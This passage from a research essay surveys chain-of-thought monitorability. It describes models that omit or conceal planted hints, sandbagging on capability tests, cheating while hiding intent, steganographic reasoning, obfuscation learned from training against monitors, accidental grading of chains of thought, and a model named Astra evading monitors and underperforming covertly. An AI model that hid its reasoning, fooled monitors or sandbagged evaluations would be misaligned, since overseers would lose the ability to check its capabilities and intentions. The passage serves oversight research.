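In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tracked how omission changed during training by testing successive versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish its intermediate stages. After training on example solutions, the model followed a planted answer 19% of the time, often while describing the conflict with its own working. In one case it wrote "I'll go with B, but I'm not sure why". After a further stage that trained it on preferred responses, it followed the planted answer less often (15%), but the share of those cases that the judge counted as concealed rose from 43% to 57%. The model had begun to rework its derivation until it reached the planted answer and to present the result as its own, which is closer to what people mean by rationalisation. Even so, the label "concealed" can overstate how much was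 left out, because 76% of the chains in that category after the final stage of training still named the planted data somewhere.

A model that was deliberately hiding misconduct would probably be most silent about the hints that look worst. In Young's results, models most often disclosed the hints involving unauthorised access and the grader, although his unauthorised-access hint told the model to use the information, which may have encouraged it to say so. Anthropic's results were mixed. *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful* notes that describing a hint as unauthorised made Claude more open about it and DeepSeek-R1 less so. A model hiding misconduct would probably also react to an audience, but when Gema and colleagues told models that someone would monitor their reasoning, the gap between user messages and tools changed by at most 7 percentage points, and not in a consistent direction.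 Current models also seem to be bad at shaping their reasoning on request. In OpenAI's tests, they complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. Ordinary omission looks like a better explanation than deliberate concealment for most of these results.

*AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful* argues that unintentional omission is worse than deliberate hiding, because models omit what drives their answers even when nothing pushes them to. That is a fair point for someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer, since she lacks the information either way. But ordinary omission leaves out what the model has no need to write, so a dangerous plan that it does need to write should still appear. A model that was deliberately hiding its reasoning would try to leave out that plan in particular.

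### When the model has to write it down

A planted answer is about the easiest thing for a model to use silently, because the model only has to copy a letter. Soon after the Anthropic paper came out, a commenter on *AI CoT reasoning is often unfaithful* argued that the tested behaviour fits easily into one forward pass, whereas much of the hope for monitoring concerns reasoning that doesn't fit, such as working out how to act against the developers without getting caught.

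Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested the reply experimentally in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). The experiment relies on a distinction that Dhoot and colleagues describe. Sometimes the model's answer is in effect already settled and the written reasoning only justifies it, so the real reason need not appear in the text. At other times the model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps, so the text has to contain them. Emmons and colleagues compared three conditions on GPQA questions: no hint, a simple hint that stated a wrong answer, and a complex hint that gave a rule for calculating one.

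One complex hint in the later replication gives the answer as (X + D) mod 4, the remainder when the sum of the two letters' numbers is divided by 4. Counting from A = 0, X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, the remainder is 2, and the hint points to option C. The Gemini models that Emmons and colleagues tested could not reliably do this kind of calculation without writing it out. They chose the hinted option much more often with a simple hint than with no hint, and frequently left the hint out of their reasoning. With a complex hint, they chose that option only about as often as with no hint, and when they did follow the hint, they often showed the calculation.

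METR, an organisation that tests the capabilities and risks of AI models, reached a similar result in August 2025. It gave models questions they could not feasibly answer without a clue and checked whether an automated monitor could tell that they had used it. METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025) says that when a model needed its chain of thought to use the clue, the chain "almost always" contained enough information for the monitor. The test measured monitorability rather than complete faithfulness. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in reward hacking, where models often reveal their intent when the hack takes several steps of reasoning but frequently don't when it is direct.

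Dhoot and colleagues repeated the Emmons experiment on eleven models from six families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For each model, they used only questions that it could normally answer correctly, so that it had less reason to grab at a hint out of ignorance. They measured silent hint-following as

Δ = (share of questions where the model follows the hint without acknowledging it) − (share where it picks that option with no hint)

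For simple hints, Δ was positive in every model, ranging from 0.03 in two open models to 0.38 in GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero in most models and fell to 0.05 in GPT-5.5. The clearest exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 0.17, but that figure isn't directly comparable because the model received a different kind of complex hint. Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, and almost always showed its working when it did.

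This is good evidence for the reply, and it covers models from 2026. But the low figures for complex hints have two possible explanations. The models may have been unable to use the hints silently, or they may have been able to decode them in writing but less inclined to follow them once they had to spell everything out. Dhoot and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between these. The second explanation would be less reassuring, because a model with a strong tendency to cheat might do so even if it had to write out the steps.

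In a follow-up experiment, they measured how much each model needed written reasoning by subtracting its accuracy when it had to answer at once from its accuracy with a chain of thought. A model that decodes every hint with written reasoning but only 25% without it (the same as guessing among four options) would score 0.75. They tested five kinds of calculation at three levels of difficulty. Nearly every model could decode nearly every hint with written reasoning, but accuracy without it depended on both the model and the task. Most models needed to write to multiply large numbers, but Opus 4.8 barely did, with a score of at most 0.12. Most could solve small logic puzzles without writing, but GPT-OSS-120B could not.

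Models mostly didn't follow hints silently, even when they could decode them silently. Silent following stayed at or below 30% for every pairing of a model with a type of calculation, including those where writing was hardly needed. Necessity therefore explains only part of the openness. A good part was habit, which Dhoot and colleagues suspect that current training reinforces and which training against a monitor could remove. They conclude that any safety case based on reading the chain of thought has to be made separately for each model. Measurements of what one model needs to write down may not hold for its successor.

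### Choices that need no working

The reply applies to behaviour that takes long calculation, but some dangerous behaviour takes very little. Suppose a model underperforms on a test of dangerous capabilities to avoid the restrictions its developers would impose after a high score. On a multiple-choice question, it has to recognise the test and pick an option it believes is wrong. Neither step looks harder than copying a planted letter, which models already do without mentioning it. A more careful scheme, such as keeping the total just below a threshold over hundreds of questions, would require tracking the score, and the model might have to write something revealing to do that.

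This gap matters for scaling decisions because developers use capability tests to judge whether a model is safe enough to deploy or build on. A model that fails these tests on purpose looks less dangerous than it is, and its reasoning could be in plain English throughout without mentioning that it chose to fail.

A model doesn't need to reason through a goal each time the goal affects an answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* reports preliminary experiments with a model trained to answer B whenever a question contained the word "government". The model then wrote reasoning that justified B on other grounds. The post also describes a hypothetical model that advises the US government and secretly wants to provoke conflicts with other countries. It could slant its advice on tariffs and military exercises a little each time, and the effect could be large over many decisions.

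The post still treats this as much less dangerous than open-ended scheming. To slant a sentence towards its goal, the model has to recognise within a single forward pass that the sentence helps, and it can't use the text to work out which policy would do the most damage. This restriction gives developers a good reason to keep models reasoning in text. Its strength depends on how much the model can work out in one pass and on whether doing damage requires a clever plan. A model advising a government might do damage without one if it has good instincts about what angers other governments.

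Such a goal is also harder to test for than a planted hint because it is in the model's parameters, so researchers can't remove it from the prompt and rerun the question.

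## Encoded reasoning and concealment learned during training

Most of the omissions so far happened without anyone pushing the model towards them. Training can also make a model's text less trustworthy without changing its architecture. In encoded reasoning, also called steganographic reasoning, the text looks ordinary but contains reasoning that readers can't recover. In obfuscation, the model learns to keep incriminating content out of its chain of thought while the behaviour continues. Encoded reasoning would undermine the argument from architecture, because a model that has to write down a long plan could write it in a form nobody understands. Obfuscation mainly removes the model's habit of writing down things it doesn't need to.

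### What encoded reasoning would take

To encode its reasoning in text, a model would need a code that it can both write and read, enough spare capacity in the text to carry the encoded reasoning, and training that rewards it for encoding.

Two people must agree on a code before they can exchange secret messages. A model that reasons in text is writing to itself, so *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) treats it as both sender and receiver. Even so, a choice of words can help later reasoning steps only if the model reliably reacts to it in the same way.

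Text can carry hidden information because there are usually several ways to word the same thought. If one token in ten offers a choice between two equally good wordings, a 10,000-token chain of thought contains 1,000 such choices and could hold 1,000 hidden bits. That is 125 bytes, enough for a short note or the result of a calculation.

However, hiding a note in text is much easier than hiding reasoning in it. To reason in disguise, a model has to work out the next hidden step and fit it into a plausible sentence about something else in a single forward pass. *NEST* (2026) prompted 34 models to do this, and the current frontier models among them could not sustain it. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) likewise found that models learn to hide a given message in innocent text more easily than they learn to reason inside such text.

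Ordinary training also gives models little incentive to disguise their reasoning, because disguise only makes the task harder if plain English leads to the right answer. The incentive appears when a developer penalises reasoning that helps the model earn its reward, because the model can then avoid the penalty by expressing the same reasoning in a form the monitor doesn't recognise.

### Strange text and hidden text

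Reasoning can become hard to read without the model hiding anything. When training scores only the final answer, nothing rewards good grammar, so a model may drop words, invent abbreviations or switch languages partway through a problem. This makes oversight harder, but an overseer can see that she doesn't understand the text and can look for a translator or a better monitor, whereas she wouldn't have that warning if the reasoning were encoded.

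It is difficult to tell encoded reasoning from harmless odd text. Anwar and colleagues reproduce a passage from OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with wording so odd that they can't tell whether it is harmless or an attempt at encoding. Several researchers have used another language model to judge whether reasoning looks suspicious, but this method can miss hidden content that looks normal and flag strange text that is a by-product of training.

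The classical way to detect hidden messages is to compare a text statistically with texts known to contain none. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular for model reasoning, because collecting such texts requires already knowing which chains of thought contain hidden content. Using examples from another model doesn't solve the problem, because normal reasoning varies greatly between models and training methods.

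### The paraphrase test

If a model hides information in its choice of words, changing the words should destroy it. In the paraphrase test, a second model rewrites the chain of thought while keeping its meaning, and researchers check whether the first model performs as well with the new version. If it does, the model was relying on the meaning of the original text rather than on information hidden in its wording.

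The simplest way to run the test is to reword each passage as the model writes it and make the model continue from the new wording. But the unfamiliar style alone may lower the model's score, so Anthropic's researchers instead collected chains from a reasoning model, had another model reword them, and trained the corresponding base model (the version before it learned to reason at length) on either the original or the reworded chains. A lower score after training on the reworded chains would suggest that the exact wording mattered.

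They tested this on 10,000 chains from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all of which had led to correct answers to maths problems. Training on the reworded chains produced almost the same accuracy as training on the originals, while training on empty chains or filler gave poor results. So the model needed its reasoning for these problems, and there was no sign that it needed anything beyond the plain meaning of the text.

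Passing this test is reassuring about the tasks it covers, but a model that uses encoded reasoning could still pass for several reasons. Some codes survive rewording. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), an early paper on paraphrasing as a defence, notes that the paraphraser must be too weak to read the hidden information and keep it. This is awkward because the paper also relies on the paraphraser to preserve everything legitimate. The base model might also fail to learn the code from a limited number of examples, so the original chains would give it no advantage over the reworded ones. And a model that solves maths problems in plain English may behave differently when it has something to hide.

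Passing the test also doesn't show that the reasoning is faithful. In the supplier example, a reworded version of the page about prices and delivery times would still omit the manager's email.

A fail would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser might have dropped a legitimate step or the reworded chains might be harder to learn from. A developer whose model fails should investigate, starting with whether a more careful paraphraser closes the performance gap. Anwar and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only frontier developer to have publicly reported tests meant to rule out encoded reasoning.

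They propose comparing readers instead of rewording the text. If a chain contains hidden information, the model that wrote it should benefit from reading it more than a similarly capable, trusted model that doesn't know the code. They call the difference the steganographic gap:

Gap = (the writer's improvement from reading the chain) − (the trusted reader's improvement from reading it)

For example, if the chain raises the writer's accuracy from 40% to 90% and the trusted reader's from 40% to 60%, the writer gains 50 percentage points and the trusted reader gains 20, a gap of 30. Dividing that gap by the writer's 50-point gain gives 0.6, so the trusted reader is missing 60% of the useful information.

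This can in principle detect codes that survive paraphrasing, and it measures what the text does instead of how it looks. But a less capable reader can benefit more from the chain than the writer because it had more to learn, which makes the gap negative. A reader from the same model family may partly understand the code, which makes the gap too small. The overseer must also choose the right question to test, since a chain can show clearly how the model solved a problem while obscuring whether it recognised the problem as a test. Anwar and colleagues had to create the hidden reasoning in their experiments artificially because current models are poor at it, so the measure has not yet been shown to work on a model that developed a code unprompted.

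### Penalties that remove the warning

Obfuscation requires much less skill than encoded reasoning, because the model only has to leave something out. Training can teach a model to do this. Suppose that on a hard coding task, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.3, while a cheat that fools the automatic tests earns 1. The developer notices that the model sometimes plans the cheat openly in its chain of thought, and adds a penalty of 1 whenever it does. Cheating openly now earns 0 and an honest attempt still earns 0.3, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1.

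Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever preceded a high reward, so the effect of penalizing bad intentions in its written reasoning depends on what the model tries. If it never cheats without writing down its intention, the penalty can make it more honest. If it sometimes cheats silently, training will strengthen that behavior, and the monitor will find fewer and fewer bad intentions while the cheating continues. There is some protection when a cheat is too complicated to carry out without writing, because the model would lose the reward if it left out the plan. But training would then reward the model for writing the plan in a code the monitor can't read.

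Training directly against a monitor can make a model harder to monitor, because the model adapts to the monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) cites several studies showing this, including *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI. OpenAI concluded from its results that rewarding well-behaved reasoning could lead a model to omit incriminating thoughts when it misbehaves, and adopted a policy of not grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the chain of thought to a person's private thoughts, and explains that training teaches the model it can think whatever it wants there without being punished.

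Leaving the chain of thought ungraded may not be enough, however. Drori and colleagues found in November 2025 that pressure on outputs alone can have a similar effect, which Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* calls spillover. One reason to expect it is that the same parameters produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns not to mention a shortcut in its answers may stop mentioning it in its reasoning too, even if no grader sees the reasoning. This problem is harder for developers to avoid than the one Baker found, because they can stop grading chains of thought but can hardly stop grading answers.

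Developers may also have good reasons to grade the reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published an issue brief also called *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It advises developers not to train chains to "look nice", but allows for process supervision, in which graders assess the steps as well as the answer. Process supervision might improve safety in other ways even if it made the reasoning less useful to a monitor.

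### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

Even developers that want to leave chains of thought alone have not always managed it. Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (the safety report published with the model) in December 2025, to clarify that it had continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes what Anthropic disclosed about other models:

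- A technical error exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes, and the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.
- A separate, earlier error affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training.
- Opus 4's reasoning was also open to grading, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

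In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. OpenAI then built an automated system to check its past training runs and found that it had made the same kind of mistake. Some of its graders, which are language models that score transcripts, had received the chains of thought of the models they were grading. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the transcripts. Redwood follows these companies closely but could not have detected the mistake from the finished models.

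Exposing a model's reasoning to a grader may do no damage, because the grader may ignore it. OpenAI found that seeing the reasoning made no easily measurable difference to graders' scores, and that its measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that measure, but did not repeat this test with GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood Research reviewed this evidence and concluded that it removed about 80% of the concern the accidental exposure would otherwise have added.

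Much of the remaining concern is about rare events. In a hypothetical example from Redwood, the model mentions a power-seeking goal in 0.1% of the affected transcripts, and the grader penalizes only those. Since 1.5% of all transcripts were affected, the penalized ones would make up 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of the total, or 15 in a million. (Redwood's review gives a figure ten times as large, which appears to be a slip.) Over a long training run, the model might learn to stop mentioning the goal, while a general monitorability score would hardly change. Redwood estimates a chance of about 3% that the accident made the models suppress such admissions.

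A model trained in this way would probably still reveal a damaging plan it had to work out in writing. But the developer would lose the occasional remark suggesting that the model has bad goals. That is a serious loss for a decision about scaling, since such a remark could be the developer's earliest reason not to build a more capable version. The problem could also spread, because developers sometimes train new models on the outputs of older ones, and the new models may learn to omit the same kinds of remarks.

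Large accidents of this kind are fairly easy to catch. Redwood Research thinks that inspecting 100 random samples of what Anthropic's graders received would probably have revealed the 8% error, if the inspector knew what to look for. The chance of missing it would have been 0.92¹⁰⁰, or roughly 1 in 4,000. But the same inspection would have missed the smaller Opus 4.6 error about 99 times in 100. An automated check could change only the reasoning in many transcripts and test whether the reward changed.

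### The same design after different training

Reinforcement learning can also make reasoning easier to monitor. Xiong and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, on tasks whose answers a program can check. The reward depended only on the answer and its format. They then tested the models, mostly with planted hints. To calculate the score, they multiplied the share of hint-influenced answers that a monitor flagged by the share of uninfluenced answers that it left unflagged. A monitor that decided by coin toss would score 0.25.

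The scores often rose quickly and then levelled off. Averaged over the two models, training on all the types of data raised the score by up to 0.15 in the first 300 steps and by another 0.09 in the next 500. With maths alone, it rose by 0.11 and then fell by 0.04. Instruction-following data, which trains a model to satisfy explicit constraints, helped most. When the researchers added a round of it after mixed training, Qwen3-4B's best score rose from 0.542 to 0.639. Models that became more capable did not reliably become easier to monitor, and training Qwen3-4B only on science made it markedly harder to monitor on coding problems and on tests for deliberate underperformance.

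These gains don't contradict the findings on obfuscation, because this training didn't penalise models for revealing bad intentions. The gains may also be smaller than they look. The more monitorable models put more attention on the prompt, which contained the hints, and tended to put less on their reasoning when answering. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a "false sense of monitorability". They checked by changing the conclusion at the end of a reasoning chain and seeing whether the final answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the monitoring scores for Qwen3-4B, but less consistently for the smaller model.

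For an architecture trigger, their most useful experiment is one in which they trained the smaller model on maths problems of different difficulty, for 400 steps each time. The scores below come from the same starting model with the same design:

| Training problems | Average score | Score on maths | Score on code | Score on science | Score on general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
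| Medium | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Hard | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Nobody asked the version trained on hard problems to hide anything. Xiong and colleagues suspect that this version solved too few of them to develop consistent habits of reasoning. An architecture trigger would still give the same result for all three versions, since they have the same layers, the same opaque serial depth and no hidden channel from one token to the next.

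Something similar may be true of frontier models. Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models write out significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. It attributes this largely to Anthropic's training, and suspects that the main cause is spillover from graded outputs rather than the accidental exposures. Differences in architecture could also play a part, but the companies keep their designs secret.

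In its brief, the Frontier Model Forum asks developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long serial work and, as a separate norm, to avoid training that reasoning to look nice. *Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues for the UK's AI Security Institute based partly on 25 expert interviews, recommends that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on. An architecture trigger requires neither the second norm nor the tracking. A developer could train its model by grading its chains of thought until they no longer mentioned misconduct, without making the trigger any more likely to fire.

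## How scale changes what models can do without text and how far they can shape it

Suppose a developer trains a much larger model without changing the architecture or letting its graders see the chain of thought. Readable reasoning can justify that step only if an overseer can learn about as much from the larger model's text as from the smaller model's. She might learn less because the larger model solves more problems without writing anything, or because it is better at controlling what it writes. Researchers have measured both abilities, and the figures from late 2026 are a good deal worse than those from 2025.

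### Scoring a monitor

*Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI published in December 2025, points out that monitorability depends on the reader as well as the text. A model might reason faithfully in French, but a monitor that can't read French would learn nothing from it. In most of OpenAI's tests, the monitor was the language model GPT-5 Thinking, and a different monitor could have produced different scores.

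To score a monitor, researchers need some independent way of knowing what the model did. OpenAI used three kinds of test:

- Intervention tests change something in the input and check whether the behaviour changes, as the hint experiments do. In one, the model gets a cybersecurity task along with a warning that it won't be deployed if it turns out to have advanced knowledge. If its performance drops, the monitor should be able to find reasoning about the warning.
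- Process tests use problems with only a few known routes to the answer. If every solution to a maths problem needs one of a handful of theorems, a correct answer implies that the model used one of them, and the monitor has to find it.
- Outcome-property tests use situations where the result reveals the behaviour. If a coding task is impossible and the model's code passes the tests anyway, the model must have tampered with something.

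In the intervention tests, the researchers tell the monitor that the model saw the warning even when it didn't. Otherwise the monitor could work out the right answer from its own instructions.

The score is the product that Xiong and colleagues also used, the true positive rate (the share of real cases that the monitor flags) times the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases that it clears):

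Score = TPR × TNR

If a monitor flags 90 of 100 transcripts that contain cheating and clears 95 of 100 that don't, it scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags everything scores 1 × 0 = 0. Plain accuracy would mislead because when only 5 transcripts in 100 contain cheating, a monitor that never flags anything is right 95% of the time. The score doesn't depend on how common cheating is, so researchers can use it to compare a model that cheats often with one that rarely does.

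A monitor with a good score can still produce many false alarms for overseers to sort through. Suppose the monitor that scored 0.855 reads 100,000 transcripts, of which 100 contain cheating. It catches 90 of those, but it also flags 5% of the 99,900 innocent ones. That is 4,995 false alarms, or about 55 for every case of cheating it catches.

### The reassuring results of 2025

OpenAI found that longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A monitor that saw only the reasoning did much better than one that saw only the model's actions and final answers, and a monitor that saw everything usually did best. *Monitoring Monitorability* describes monitorability as generally quite low when the monitor sees only actions and final answers, and also when the chains of thought are short. The result without chains of thought indicates roughly how well overseers could monitor models if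 latent reasoning replaced the text altogether.

Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability, even in the largest models that OpenAI tested. A small model that reasons at length can often match a large one that reasons briefly, and OpenAI found the small one easier to monitor. The small model uses more computing power, however, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Part of the danger in a larger model is therefore that it needs fewer words for the same problem. A developer could avoid some of that danger by running a smaller model for longer, but every request would need the extra computing power, and a competitor using a larger model could offer the same answers faster and more cheaply.

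The researchers also got better results by asking a model follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies. They wrote that the scaling trends so far "do not seem to give particular reasons for worry", at least for models that reason at medium or high effort. But they listed reasons monitorability might decline later, including that larger models may rely less on written reasoning.

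### Solving problems without writing

Researchers measure no-text capability by telling a model to answer immediately and checking that it wrote no reasoning first. They usually rate a problem's difficulty by estimating how long it would take a person. They then fit a curve to the model's success rate as problems get longer and find the length at which it succeeds half the time, called its 50% time horizon. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, made early measurements of this kind on maths problems.

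*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* applied the method in September 2026 to Astra, the model that OpenAI released that month. It used 37 sets of test problems, 31 of which require a single-token answer, from an earlier paper called *Think Fast*. That paper had put GPT-5.5 at 3 minutes. Astra was nearly too good for the tests, scoring at least 98% on ten of them, and a curve fitted to tests that a model always passes gives little idea of where it would start to fail. The estimate changes enormously with how one deals with this:

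| Treatment of the tests | Astra's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Median of the 16 tests that still give a usable estimate | 2–3 minutes |
| One curve, leaving out tests with almost no variation in results | 9.2 minutes |
| One curve, adding ten imaginary sets of long problems that Astra always fails | 18.7 minutes |
| One curve through the 31 real single-token tests | 2.5 hours |

The post's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. *Think Fast* had predicted that horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade, so if the guess is right, the change came years early. The earlier figure for GPT-5.5 was uncertain too, with an interval from under 1 minute to 62 minutes, and the post treats the 2–3 minutes in the first row as the better comparison with GPT-5.5. It is therefore hard to tell from the horizons alone how much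 changed between the two models.

The raw scores are more convincing. Without writing out their reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 39% of the competition maths problems and Astra solved 77%. On ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract pattern puzzles, the scores were 28% and 92%, and on the hardest GPQA science questions they were 64% and 89%. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 tests. Part of the gain may be due to the prompt, because the researchers gave Astra a new one that was better at getting immediate answers.

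The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made its own estimates using maths problems, measured by how long the problems take students who are good at maths competitions. Its first figure for Astra was 30 minutes, which OpenAI published with a warning that some of the problems might have been in Astra's training data. By December the estimate was about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings. No model AISI had tested before Astra got beyond about 6 minutes.

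### More work in the same pass

A longer no-text horizon weakens the argument from architecture even if the architecture stays the same. The number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into one forward pass, but training determines what the model does in each step. A chess master who looks at a board for five seconds gets much further than a beginner would in the same time, because she recognises positions that the beginner has to work through. A better-trained model can likewise recognise in one step something that an older model had to derive in ten.

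If a harmful plan takes 15 minutes of thought, a model with a 6-minute horizon would probably have to write some of it down, but a model with a 40-minute horizon might not. The two models could have the same opaque serial depth, and an architecture trigger might not distinguish between them.

Astra isn't a clean example of this because it also uses a small amount of recurrent depth, and people dispute how much that contributes. But some of its gains seem to involve step-by-step work that was supposed to require text. In one test, the model has to follow a chain of look-ups, each depending on the one before. GPT-5.5 solved 63% of these problems without writing, and Astra solved all of them, including those with ten look-ups.

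More text can also help a model without telling a reader anything about its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* found that adding the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition maths problem raised Astra's score by about 12 percentage points. The numbers were unrelated to the problems, but they gave the model extra columns in the grid of layers and tokens. It could use these for parallel work, though not for a longer chain of dependent steps. Gains on other tests were mostly small, and the score fell on one test about scheming. Still, the maths result shows that longer text doesn't always give a monitor better evidence.

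There are good reasons not to read a 40-minute horizon as 40 minutes of secret plotting. Some maths problems take people a long time but yield quickly to someone who remembers the right trick. Astra was still bad at some puzzles that people finish much sooner, solving 31% of sudokus and 15% of KenKens (a related number puzzle) without writing. The 50% success rate matters too. In the fit that gave 18.7 minutes, the chance of solving a problem that takes a person t minutes is roughly

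P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / 18.7)^0.55)

Astra's chance of success is one half at t = 18.7, but it reaches 80% only on problems as short as about 1.5 minutes. If a plot had ten steps that all had to work, it would succeed about once in 1,000 attempts with a 50% chance at each step, and about once in nine with an 80% chance.

One commenter on the post argues that even four minutes is enough for a person to wonder about escaping and think of harmless-looking ways to investigate, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replies that 15 to 60 minutes is too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, if companies are moderately competent, but finds the trend extremely worrying. The reply seems more accurate about the present, because each new burst of hidden thought can build on a previous one at length only if the result gets into the text. However,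 the model may be able to record that result in a form that reveals little.

A model may need written reasoning to do a task and still write nothing that looks suspicious. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a long commentary on OpenAI's safety report, illustrates this with a revolutionary who knows that the secret police will read his notebook. He can't write down that he is planning a revolution, but he can use the notebook for train times and the price of eggs. How much a monitor catches depends on whether the model has to write the incriminating part.

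### Following instructions about the reasoning

Controllability is a model's ability to shape the reasoning text it writes. OpenAI's March 2026 paper *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* measured it by giving models ordinary test questions along with instructions about their reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid a certain word. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instructions. OpenAI ran more than 13,000 such tasks on 13 models.

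The models were very bad at this. Many noticed that they were breaking the instruction and kept breaking it. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes how GPT-5.2 was told not to write "XOR", remarked that it had already written it, and then wrote it four more times. The same models did much better when the instruction applied to their final answers, complying between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time, so they understood what to do but had trouble doing it while they reasoned.

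OpenAI says that no current frontier model scored above 15.4% for control over its reasoning, but The Decoder gives a score of 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI didn't count Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then about a year old, as a current frontier model. If so, poor control was less widespread than the 15.4% figure suggests.

Among open models, larger ones had somewhat more control over their reasoning text, although the effect tapered off. Longer reasoning reduced this control, and so did reinforcement learning, which cut one small OLMo model's score by more than a factor of ten. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by at most about four percentage points. An automatic search for better prompts also helped, but mostly with the kinds of instruction used in the search.

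This was encouraging for anyone who hoped to keep scaling text-reasoning models. Larger models had more control over their reasoning, but more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which developers also scale, reduced that control. OpenAI said it did not know why control was so poor or whether that would last. It called the test a "canary", an early warning of models learning to hide their reasoning, and began to publish the result for each new frontier model.

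The warning came within six months. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's safety report for Astra, which compared chains of thought 750 to 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking controlled 1.7% of them, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%. OpenAI had earlier reported 0.3% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, but that was for reasoning 10,000 characters long, and length makes a large difference. Comparing chains of similar length may understate the change, because Astra tends to write shorter chains, which are easier to control.

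The March results on reinforcement learning don't seem to hold for Astra either. *Astra is hard to monitor* reports that Astra's control increased during training. A trend measured on a 7-billion-parameter open model was never strong evidence about a frontier model trained differently, but it was much of the evidence that scaling might be safe in this respect.

### Astra under a monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. This makes Astra's greater control over its reasoning matter more. OpenAI first tested this without encouraging the model to hide anything. Part of the decline came from Astra using fewer words, which gave the monitor less information. In some tests, monitorability stayed almost perfect. *Astra is hard to monitor* interprets the results as showing that the decline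 was concentrated where a model would have most reason to hide its thinking, such as destructive actions and questions about health.

OpenAI then tested how Astra behaved when it knew about the monitor or was told to evade it. Astra sometimes wrote disproportionately little when it knew about the monitor and was doing something bad. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that some successful simulated attacks contained actions but no written reasoning. Explicitly telling Astra to evade monitoring reduced monitorability further, while telling it to become more monitorable made no difference.

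The result on deliberate underperformance is the most serious one for decisions about scaling. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test and hide that it was doing so, Astra could do this even against monitors designed to catch it. OpenAI concluded that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Developers would then be relying on capability scores they could not check by reading the model's reasoning. They could still look for inconsistencies, such as a model failing easy questions after passing harder ones of the same kind.

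Other results were more reassuring. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could do hidden reasoning inside text about something else. When Astra had to solve a secret maths problem alongside another task, a monitor looking for irrelevant maths always found it. Monitors that read only actions worked better on Astra than on earlier models. Tomek Korbak, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, says the monitors it uses in practice, which see both reasoning and actions, still work reliably. OpenAI infers that the risk is mostly limited to misbehaviour that doesn't need written reasoning. The notebook example weakens this reassurance, because it shows why a model might be able to write down the reasoning it needs to misbehave without writing anything incriminating.

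Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret. Financial Express reports that Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90 of those cases, but it flagged Astra only 45 times. If the monitor still caught 90% of cases, Astra misbehaved 50 times, half as often as Sol. If it caught only 45%, Astra misbehaved 100 times, as often as Sol. Detection probably fell much less than that, because the full monitors still work well, but without the detection rate we can't tell how much of the drop in warnings reflects better behavior.

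### Why the text became less informative

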